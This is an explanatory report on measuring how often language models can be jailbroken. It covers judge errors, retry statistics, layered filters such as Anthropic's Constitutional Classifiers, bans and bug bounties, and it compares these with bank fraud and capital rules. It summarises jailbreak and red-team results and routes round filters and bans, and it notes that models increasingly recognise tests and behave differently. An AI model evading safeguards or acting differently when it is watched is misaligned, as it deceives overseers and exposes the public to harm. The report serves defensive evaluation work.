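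Human labels contain errors too. When Timm and colleagues checked their judge on 100 responses from GPT-5.5, the first human labels included five successful jailbreaks, none of which the judge had flagged. Reviewers then re-examined the disputed responses without knowing the earlier verdicts and decided that none was a success, which lowered the measured rate in that sample from 5% to zero. They reviewed only the responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, so any mistakes the two shared would have remained.

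A judge's error rate can also change with the kind of response it grades. Maple and colleagues found that their judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of harmful ones in a set of 859 human-labelled responses. At those error rates, the benchmark would report a failure rate of at least 37.9% for every model, even one that never failed. But the reported averages were 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under attack, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark, perhaps because more of the responses there were plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the published failure rates, or to tell whether a model that scored 0.1% deserves the top grade.

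Some judges undercount successful attacks, and others overcount them. FAR.AI's judge mostly missed real jailbreaks, while in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of protections for AI agents, every error found in the audit was a failed attack that the judge had counted as a success. A language model used as a judge may also refuse to assess harmful material. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model as the judge to reduce this problem.

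### One set of responses, four success rates

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much judges can disagree. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, and sampled 100 responses to each. They used no jailbreak and left the temperature at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models.

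| How they judged the responses | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule: no listed refusal phrase | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B, a language model with written scoring instructions | 50% |
| Manual inspection | about 42% |

The keyword rule counts any response without a familiar refusal phrase as a failure. Some of the responses it counted were incoherent text containing words from the request. The manual figure is probably closest to the truth, but Nguyen and colleagues call it informal because it rests on one author's subjective judgement, with no written criteria. The language model's verdicts mostly agreed with that author's judgement.

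When the researchers sampled one response to each of the 50 requests, all three automated judges reported a failure rate of 0%. This is consistent with the later result, in which 42% of the requests succeeded at least once across 5,000 responses. By the rule of three, no failures in 50 attempts is compatible with an average failure rate of up to about 6% per attempt. As few as 21 failures among the 5,000 responses, a rate of 0.42%, would be enough to produce the later result.

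Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses and its errors are independent, then by the retry formula, a model that never fails will appear to have an ASR@100 of 39%. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may therefore be useless for measuring attack success over repeated attempts.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. Across three models, translation-based attacks had the highest success rate of eight methods under the keyword rule (96%) but the lowest under the language-model judge (2.7%). For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

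### Other sources of error

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, but 100 responses to one request tell a tester much less than single responses to 100 requests. Suppose that 3,000 attempts consist of 30 requests with 100 responses each. If the outcome depends entirely on the request, the test has only 30 independent trials and the upper bound is 9.5%, not 0.1%. In less extreme cases, testers can estimate the equivalent number of independent attempts with

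effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of responses per request and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same request. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 attempts are worth about 275, which raises the bound to 1.1%.

A test can also contain the wrong mix of requests. Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of blunt requests and 1% of ambiguous ones. If 90% of the test requests are blunt and the rest are ambiguous, the measured failure rate is 0.11%. If real requests are split evenly between the two types, the rate in real use is 0.51%. Adding more test requests in the same mix would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Maple and colleagues state that their prompts are not a random sample of each type of harm. Their reviewers preferred short, direct requests that were easy to combine with jailbreaks.

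A model can respond safely for reasons unrelated to its safeguards. A weak model may fail to decode a disguised request and give a harmless answer, which is counted as safe. The failure rate could then rise when a more capable version understands the request. This is one possible explanation for why three large models in the MLCommons benchmark failed less often under attack than on plain requests.

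The tested model may differ from the one people use. Developers update models, filters and settings, and each change can make an earlier result out of date. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. Running more tests doesn't correct for this, because the model could refuse in all of them and still fail after release.

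A model may be trained on public test prompts, either by accident or because its developer wants a better score. It may then refuse those prompts reliably but be no more likely to refuse similar ones. Partly for this reason, MLCommons keeps its attacks and the details of its judge private. Nguyen and colleagues instead recommend publishing the requests so that others can repeat the test. MLCommons tries to meet both aims by letting authorised auditors and trusted researchers inspect the private material.

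Keeping prompts private doesn't prevent every overlap between a test and the models being tested. After testing eight models, Maple and colleagues discovered that one of them had also helped generate one of the attacks. They kept the results, disclosed the overlap and calculated that it could not have changed the model's grade.

### What a usable report states

The table combines the main recommendations of Nguyen and colleagues with the requirements that follow from the calculations above.

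| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Requests | Where they came from, how the testers chose them, and how many were distinct |
| Attempts | How many the attacker could make per request, when the attacker stopped, and whether the rate is per attempt or per request |
| Attacker | Skill, knowledge of the safeguards, access to the model, time, money and help from other models |
| Judge | The definition of a failure, and the judge's rates of false alarms and misses on similar responses |
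| Safeguard layers | Which filters, account limits and monitoring were switched on |
| Model | The exact version, settings and test dates |
| Uncertainty | The interval, its confidence level, and any allowance for related attempts |

A description of the attacker's budget should include more than the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the same model and found that one led by 32 percentage points. After they changed the number of responses each attack could use and the structure of one attack's search, the same attack trailed by 50 points. They also recommend recording calls to other models, because an attack that sends the target five messages may use far more computation to write them than the message count suggests.

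They also recommend sending the plain request as many times as the attack is attempted. Suppose an attack gets answers to 40% of requests when each is tried 100 times. If sending each plain request 100 times gets answers to 35%, most of the attack's success comes from repetition, and limiting attempts may help more than training the model against that attack.

A usable result might read: "In March, testers with ordinary paid accounts and no knowledge of the filters made up to ten attempts at each of 3,000 different requests, with all filters on and account suspensions off. Two people read every response. Three requests got disallowed help, or 0.10%, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.29%." Readers can tell from this, but not from "99.9% safe", which attackers the number covers and how far off it might be.

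## How layered safeguards and limits on attempts lower the risk

A developer can change three things: the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts, and how long a jailbreak keeps working after someone finds it. Suppose that attackers make 10,000 attempts a day to find a new jailbreak, and that one attempt in 100,000 finds one. If each jailbreak gives people 50 harmful answers a day and works for 20 days, the total over a year is

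10,000 × 1/100,000 × 365 × 50 × 20 = 36,500 harmful answers

Refusal training and filters lower the success rate, bans and identity checks limit the number of attempts, and patches shorten the time a jailbreak works. Halving any one of these three quantities halves the total, and halving all three cuts it to about 4,600.

### Two layers that each miss 5%

Suppose a harmful request has to get past two filters, each of which misses 5% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful requests get through (5% × 5%). If both filters miss exactly the same requests, the second adds nothing and 5% get through.

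Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same requests, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

| Correlation between misses | Share that gets past both filters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
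| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two filters' misses nearly triples the share of harmful requests that gets past both. A developer deciding whether to add a second filter should therefore test it on the harmful requests that the first one misses and measure how many it catches, because its miss rate on all harmful requests can be very misleading.

### Why layers fail together

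*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes how accident researchers picture protections as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. The holes in real safeguards line up more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

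Filters trained on similar data tend to miss the same requests. If the training examples contain few requests in a particular language, both filters will probably be weak in that language. Some requests are also harder to recognise. Suppose that one harmful request in ten is hard, and that each filter misses half of the hard requests and none of the others. Each filter then misses 5% of all harmful requests. Even if the filters err independently on each hard request, 2.5% of all harmful requests get past both, ten times the 0.25% predicted by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

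Safeguards of different kinds may be less likely to miss the same attacks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions missed 5.2% when combined, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed rules combined with one AI judge missed 1.3%, about the rate expected for independent misses. However, nobody in this test was trying to evade the rules, and an attacker who knew them could write an action that matches none.

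Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two small, old models, using attacks that adapt to each safeguard. They found that much of the overlap in the safeguards' failures came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. On the main model, a separate filter model cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. The filter model let through 19% of attacks of a second kind.

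Estimates based on how each safeguard performed individually understated how many attacks would get through all seven combined. They also predicted that the seven together would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but the actual figure was 83%. Some safeguards change the prompt before it reaches the next one, which may explain the extra refusals.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for a layered system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters around Claude, one for requests and one for replies. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and replies, and the researchers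 train the filters on these.

The researchers first built a strict prototype and paid outsiders to attack it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one jailbreak that would make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No jailbreak in their 113 reports drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Only four reports included an answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

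A test on a sample of the participants' prompts shows what each layer contributed.

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and request filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

The reply filter stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the request filter. Refusal training did little here, partly because these prompts came from people working to get around it.

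The prototype withstood 3,000 hours of human attack but was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a milder version to block requests about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The prototype's result doesn't show that the milder version, which rarely refused harmless requests, would withstand human attack as well.

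Anthropic also put a protected model online for a week in February 2025 and invited the public to break it. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people who got past at least the first of eight questions had more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Real attackers would have had a harder time, because the demo told participants whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout.

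### The cost of screening for rare requests

An extra 0.38% of refusals sounds small, but almost all requests to a chat service are harmless. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, the results are:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

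The filter raises about ten false alarms for each true one, even though it is right 99.9% of the time. If the developer refuses every flagged request, it refuses about ten harmless requests for each harmful one. If people review the flagged requests instead and spend five minutes on each, every million requests the filter checks create about 92 hours of work.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it reviews only the 1,099 flagged requests, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first filter's, it leaves about 94 true alarms and 10 false ones.

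This arrangement is called a cascade, and a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. The two 5% filters from the earlier example let through 0.25% of harmful requests when either can block a request on its own, but 9.75% when both must flag a request before the system refuses it. A cascade therefore needs a first stage that flags almost anything suspicious, which is practical because a flag at that stage only sends the request on for a closer look.

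### The 2026 version

Anthropic's next system is a cascade of this kind. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate filters with "exchange classifiers", which read a reply together with the conversation that led to it. They then reduced the computation the system needs by using a linear probe as the first stage. A probe is a simple formula that scores how harmful the exchange looks, using numbers the main model has already computed while writing. In one example in the paper, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation than a small separate filter model.

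The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a classifier were more independent than those of two classifiers, even though the probe and classifier had learned from the same kind of data. Combining a probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it used less compute. This fits Yang's result that mixing kinds of safeguard works better than adding more of one kind.

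The researchers paid people to attack four systems. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got usable answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older two-filter system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
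| First cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the classifiers need less compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the main model. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but the drop is about a third when compared with the older system in the table.

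The evidence for better protection is weaker than it appears in the table. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, about a quarter of the older system's rate. But even if it were no better than the older one, testers would find one or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems protected different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and prizes along the way.

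Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. The paid testers hadn't found one for the first cascade either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper.

### Backups inside the model

Developers can also build redundancy into refusal training itself. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that refusal in several open-weight models depended heavily on a single internal signal, a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it reads a request. Six kinds of jailbreak all weakened this signal. Coalson and Hong call such models "fail-open" because they comply when one part fails.

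Their training method finds the signal a model uses to refuse, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then looks for the new signal, blocks both, and trains again, continuing for ten rounds. To check that the signals worked as backups for each other, the researchers removed all ten from a trained Llama 3 8B. Its rate of harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%. The same test raised the rate to 97% in a model trained with only the latest signal blocked in each round.

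They also tested the method against an attack that makes up to 7,200 random variations of each request.

| Model | Before, 7,200 tries | After, 1,200 tries | After, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 82% | 7.5% | 12% |

These are large reductions against a very persistent attacker, but both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Two competing training methods did better on Gemma, at 8% and 10%. All the 7,200-try results are multiples of 2%, which suggests the test used only about 50 requests, so the differences may be due to chance.

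The method's main advantage over its competitors may be that it causes fewer refusals of harmless requests. On IBM's newer but still small Granite 4.1 8B, it cut the average success rate of six attacks from 46% to 1.9%. A competing method cut it to 0.7%, but the model then answered only 38% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with all of them under Coalson and Hong's method. Their method did worse on Llama 2, which went from answering 72% of such prompts to 46%. The researchers did not test Granite with thousands of retries, or test any models trained to reason at length before answering, which may refuse differently.

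### Bans and identity checks

Success keeps growing with retries even after better training, so developers also need to limit the number of tries. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and that after each failed attempt the developer has a 20% chance of noticing and banning the account. The attacker can try again from the same account only if the attempt fails and no ban follows, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.80, or 79.2%. With p as the chance of success and b as the chance of a ban, an account's overall chance of success is

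p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − b)] = 0.01 / 0.208 ≈ 4.8%

An attacker who is never banned would succeed eventually. Bans limit the average account to fewer than five attempts, but an attacker who can open 20 accounts still has a 63% chance of succeeding with at least one.

| Success per attempt | Ban after each failure | One account | 20 accounts | Average number of accounts for one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
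| 1% | 5% | 16.8% | 97.5% | 6 |
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 63% | 21 |
| 1% | 50% | 2.0% | 33% | about 50 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 201 |

Bans therefore work well only if new accounts are hard to get. If an account requires only an email address and costs the attacker a dollar, one success costs about $21. If the developer checks identity documents and a false identity costs $50, a success costs about $1,040, and the attacker risks getting caught with each purchase. A bank that blocks a card after several wrong PINs has an easier task, because a thief can't request another card for the same account.

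Better filters and stricter bans reinforce each other. Cutting the success rate by a factor of ten, to 0.1%, means an attacker needs about ten times as many accounts. But bans do little against someone who already has a working jailbreak, perhaps one developed on another model.

False alarms limit how strict a ban policy can be. With the 0.1% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a week has about a 65% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. A developer that banned people after one flag would soon lose most of its regular users. If it banned them only after three flags in a week, it would wrongly ban about one such user in 17,000 each year. Someone sending a stream of harmful requests to a filter that catches 99% of them would still usually be banned after the third.

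False alarms affect some users more than others, which that estimate doesn't account for. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist could easily reach three flags in a week of normal work. Identity checks may help with this too, if a developer uses them to give verified researchers more leeway.

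Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest measuring bans by the delay they cause. In their example, a hypothetical developer has one team attack the model without real bans and a second team look for ways around the identity checks. Each time the first team would have lost an account, the developer adds the time the second team needed to get a new one. Suppose a harmful project needs 200 answers and would take 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting around the safeguards adds 100 days, the project takes 120 days, and the developer can ask experts how many people would keep going that long.

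### Finding and fixing jailbreaks

A jailbreak keeps working until the developer notices it and then fixes it. If noticing takes 19 days and fixing takes one, doubling the speed of the fix saves only half a day out of 20. Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting weaknesses, mainly shorten the time it takes to notice.

Bounty hunters can also find a jailbreak before any attacker does. If they search in the same way as attackers and make three times as many attempts, they will find about three quarters of the jailbreaks first. Bounties work less well when attackers search differently or have better tools, as with the experts who broke Anthropic's first cascade.

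Anthropic's published payments are modest. It paid $95,000 during the two-month test of the prototype, with up to $15,000 for a single report. The estimated effort averages 4,720 hours, so this comes to about $20 an hour, and most participants presumably earned much less. For the public demo, Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000. A criminal group or government that expected to gain more than these amounts could afford a longer search.

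The bounty programme also uncovered a mistake in how Sharma and colleagues had connected the filters to the model. They found it by investigating a report that had looked like a universal jailbreak. Testers who examine the filters separately wouldn't find such a mistake.

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its model and filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice attacker could afford them, and allows itself a month to fix a serious weakness or restrict access. In the researchers' simulation, the risk crosses the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough. But this assumes that a novice needs weeks or months to cause large-scale harm, and the researchers say a month would be too slow for harm that takes only a few days. The 24-hour and one-month figures are illustrative.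 By comparison, Anthropic took just under three weeks to fix the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak.

Fixing a jailbreak quickly helps less if the fix blocks only one exact prompt. Retraining on new jailbreaks can also block similar prompts, but the developer has to test whether it does.

### Open-weight models

Bans, identity checks and patches don't affect someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. That person can try as often as the hardware allows and can also remove the model's trained refusals.

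With more robust training, removing a model's refusals can do more damage to its general abilities. Coalson and Hong tried to disable refusals by editing models directly. Three of four ordinary models then complied with at least 85% of harmful requests while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tests. Models with the more robust training typically lost about 19% before they complied that often, so an attacker could still get answers to most harmful requests, but from a worse model.

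## How banks decide which failures to tolerate

Banks have dealt with rare failures and persistent attackers for much longer than AI developers have. A bank could stop nearly all card fraud by declining nearly all card payments, but it would lose its customers, so it accepts some fraud and decides how much. The limit for fraud is a share of the money customers pay. For PINs and fingerprints, the limit is an impostor's chance of getting in before the account locks. For trading and lending, it is how often losses may exceed an estimate, or the bank's capital, over a year.

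### Fraud: a limit in money

EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments, which means the customer has to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. This check stops many thieves, but it also makes some honest customers give up on a purchase. The law therefore lets a payment provider, such as a bank or card processor, skip the check when the risk is low.

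*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the relevant chapter of the EU rules, sets three conditions for exempting a payment. The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment must not exceed a reference rate, the payment must not exceed a maximum amount, and an automatic risk analysis must find no warning signs, such as unusual spending. The reference rates come from the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No …/* (2017).

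| Maximum payment | Reference fraud rate, cards | Reference fraud rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can skip the check on card payments of up to €250. No provider can use this exemption for payments above €500.

The fraud rate is the value of a provider's fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all its remote payments of the same type. According to *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, stolen money counts even if the provider recovers it, and the total includes payments that went through the full check. The rate therefore measures how well the provider's controls work as a whole, not its final losses. According to the EBA, the EU's banking authority, providers calculate the rate over a rolling 90 days, and each needs only its own rate to be low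 enough, whatever the rates of the other firms involved in the payment.

Because the fraud rate counts money instead of payments, a large fraud uses up more of the allowance than a small one. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 card payments averaging €50, for a total of €5 million. A rate of 0.13% allows €6,500 of fraud, which could be 130 payments of €50 or 13 of €500. At the strictest card limit, 0.01%, a single €500 fraud would use up the whole allowance. An attack success rate, by contrast, counts every harmful request equally.

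The allowed fraud rate falls as the payment amount rises because the same rate causes larger losses on larger payments. If fraud on exempt payments matched the reference rate, the average loss would be 13 cents on a €100 card payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. At a rate of 0.13%, the average loss on a €500 payment would be 65 cents. Large payments without a check are probably also more attractive to thieves. The limit applies to fraud across all of a provider's remote card payments, so only providers with little fraud overall can exempt the larger ones.

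A provider that goes over the limit has to tell its supervisor immediately. If it stays over for two quarters in a row, it loses the exemption for that band of payments until its rate has been low enough for a full quarter. A provider therefore has to keep measuring its rate to keep the exemption.

The EU is replacing these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 22 April 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR*, the regulation keeps strong authentication and explains in more detail how the exemptions should apply. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect new technical standards on exemptions and fraud statistics 12 months after the regulation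 enters into force. They expect that providers will have to comply in the first half of 2028. The current percentages will probably apply until then, and the new standards could change them.

### Authentication: a limit that allows for retries

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and a bank card typically locks after three wrong guesses. A thief who guesses at random, without repeating a guess, has a 3 in 10,000 (0.03%) chance of getting in. With unlimited tries, the thief would always succeed, so a PIN this short works only because the bank counts wrong guesses and locks the card.

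The 0.03% applies to one card and to random guesses. A thief with 1,000 stolen cards has about a 26% chance of guessing at least one PIN. Customers also don't choose their PINs at random. If 5% of them used one of the three most popular PINs, a thief who tried those three would succeed 5% of the time, more than 160 times as often as by guessing randomly.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a US technical standard, sets similar limits for people logging in to federal agencies' services. Banks don't have to follow it, but it is an unusually clear example of pairing a failure rate with a limit on attempts. A biometric system, such as a fingerprint reader, must have a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group. This is the chance that it accepts a stranger who makes no effort to imitate the owner.

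After five failed attempts in a row, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50, it must switch off biometric login. The limits rise to 10 and 100 if the system is good enough at detecting fakes, such as a mask or a copied fingerprint. The table applies the retry formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, to these and other NIST limits. The PIN figures are for someone who never repeats a wrong guess.

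| Method | Chance per attempt | Maximum attempts | Chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank card, four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Device, four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Six-digit one-time code | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Biometric, no detection of fakes | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Biometric, with detection of fakes | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

The biometric figures are upper limits because repeated attempts by the same person aren't independent. A stranger whose face doesn't match on the first attempt is unlikely to match on the fiftieth.

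The false match rate matters as much as the cap on attempts. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reports that NIST tightened the rate from 1 in 1,000, which reflects better technology. At the old rate, a stranger making 50 independent attempts would have had a 4.9% chance of at least one false match. The change first appeared in a draft, and the final version dates to July 2025, according to a notice on NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024).

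These percentages are a poor guide to how often an attacker with a good fake would succeed. NIST recommends that systems accept fewer than 7% of fakes in testing. At 7%, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 0.1% for a stranger who doesn't use a fake. This helps explain why NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical object, such as a phone or security key, which the attacker would also have to steal.

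A lower cap would stop more attackers but lock out more rightful users. NIST chose its general limit of 100 attempts as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of recovering an account. It also recommends that biometric systems reject the rightful user less than 5% of the time. If those rejections were independent, a user would fail five times in a row about once in 3 million logins, but someone with a cut finger may fail every time. This is one reason NIST requires an alternative to biometrics.

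The caps count consecutive failures, and NIST recommends resetting the count when the owner logs in successfully. Suppose an attacker makes 99 guesses a day at a six-digit code and the owner logs in every day. The attacker never reaches the limit and has about a 3.5% chance of getting in over a year, compared with 0.01% if the account had locked after 100 guesses. A system that faces this kind of attacker also has to track the total number of attempts.

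### Trading losses: a limit per year

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies estimate every day how much they could lose. A 99% estimate is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If the estimate is €10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. If losses that large happen much more often, the estimate is too low, and so is any capital requirement based on the same model.

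The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulation, requires banks to count the days, out of the past 250, on which the loss exceeded the estimate. This is called back-testing, and each such day is an exception. Up to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (amber in the current standard), and ten or more in the red zone. If exceptions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of landing in each zone.

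| True frequency of exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of days, as intended | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% of days | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% of days | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A year of data is too little to tell a good model from a slightly bad one. A bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone by chance alone, while a bank whose model produces twice as many exceptions as it should has a 44% chance of staying in it. Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other.

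Because of this uncertainty, the Basel Committee raises the penalty gradually. Under its current standard, banks multiply their modelled capital requirement by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.7 with five exceptions and by 1.92 with nine. In the red zone the multiplier is 2, and supervisors presume that the model is faulty, because an accurate one would reach that zone only about once in 4,000 years. An individual trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year has to stop using the bank's own model to set its capital requirement.

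The 99% level lets supervisors test the model within a reasonable time. An estimate that losses should exceed only once in 10,000 days would be more cautious, but supervisors would usually see no exceptions for decades, even with quite a bad model. A bank can also survive an exception, since it only means that the day's loss was larger than the bank predicted.

The count of exceptions does not measure the size of each loss. If the estimate is €10 million, a loss of €11 million and a loss of €500 million each count as one exception. The current standard therefore bases the capital requirement on the average loss across the worst 2.5% of outcomes and uses the count of exceptions at the 99% level to check the model.

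### Capital: a limit on the failure of the bank

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. For banks that use their own risk estimates for lending, the Basel standard is meant to require enough capital to cover losses in 99.9% of years. This is much stricter than the 99% used for a single day's trading because the bank's survival and its depositors' money are at stake.

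Most of the capital is for years in which many borrowers default together. The Basel formula starts with the average chance of default, PD, and calculates the default rate in a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse:

bad-year default rate = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability, and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly the borrowers' fortunes move together. For large companies with a PD of 1%, the Basel rules set R at about 0.19, and the formula gives a bad-year default rate of 14%.

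A bank with 1,000 such loans of equal size therefore expects ten defaults in an average year but has to prepare for about 140. If the defaults were independent, it would need to prepare for only 21. Correlation increases the risk here, as it does when two filters miss the same harmful requests.

If the bank loses 40% of the value of each defaulted loan, the bad year costs it 5.6% of its lending. The bank expects to lose 0.4% in an average year and covers that with interest and money it sets aside. The other 5.2% has to come from capital, before an adjustment for the length of the loans.

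No one can check the 99.9% standard the way supervisors check the daily estimate. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a bank's annual chance of failing is below 1 in 1,000. Supervisors therefore have to rely on the formula, the data behind it and extra margins for error. Even a bank that exactly meets the standard has about a 3% chance of exhausting its capital within 30 years. Such failures would also tend to happen at the same time, because a recession affects many banks at once.

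### Who pays for the failures

Under the EU payments directive that still applies, a provider normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer who loses a card pays at most €50 of the resulting losses, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. If their provider didn't require strong authentication, they pay nothing unless they acted fraudulently. A provider that skips a check for convenience risks its own money, so it has a reason to skip only the checks it doesn't need.

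The new regulation will move more losses to providers, though legal and trade summaries differ on how far. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* says that providers will have to fully refund customers whom criminals trick into sending money. RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* links full compensation to a provider's failure to use robust fraud prevention. Having to refund every victim would give providers a reason to keep improving their checks, but if they pay only when those checks fall short, they may stop once they meet the required standard.

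Banks can afford to refund small losses because the total is predictable when there are many customers. Suppose a million customers each have a 0.1% chance of losing €500 in a year. The bank can expect about 1,000 losses, costing €500,000, or 50 cents per customer. If the losses are independent, the total will be within about 6% of that in 19 years out of 20. Adding 50 cents to each customer's annual fees would hardly matter to anyone, and it would cover refunds for customers whom a €500 loss could leave unable to pay the rent.

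A 0.1% annual chance of a single €500 million loss has the same average cost, €500,000 a year. But a fund that collected that amount each year would need 1,000 years to save enough, and the loss could come in the first year. Insurance can cover part of the loss by pooling the risk across banks, and capital has to absorb much of the rest. Both work less well if the same event hits many banks at once.

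Tolerating some fraud can also be cheaper than preventing it. Suppose a provider handles €1 billion in sales a year, and checking every payment would cut fraud from 0.10% to 0.02% of sales, saving €800,000. If the extra check made 1% of honest customers give up, shops would lose €10 million in sales and, at a 20% profit margin, €2 million in profit.

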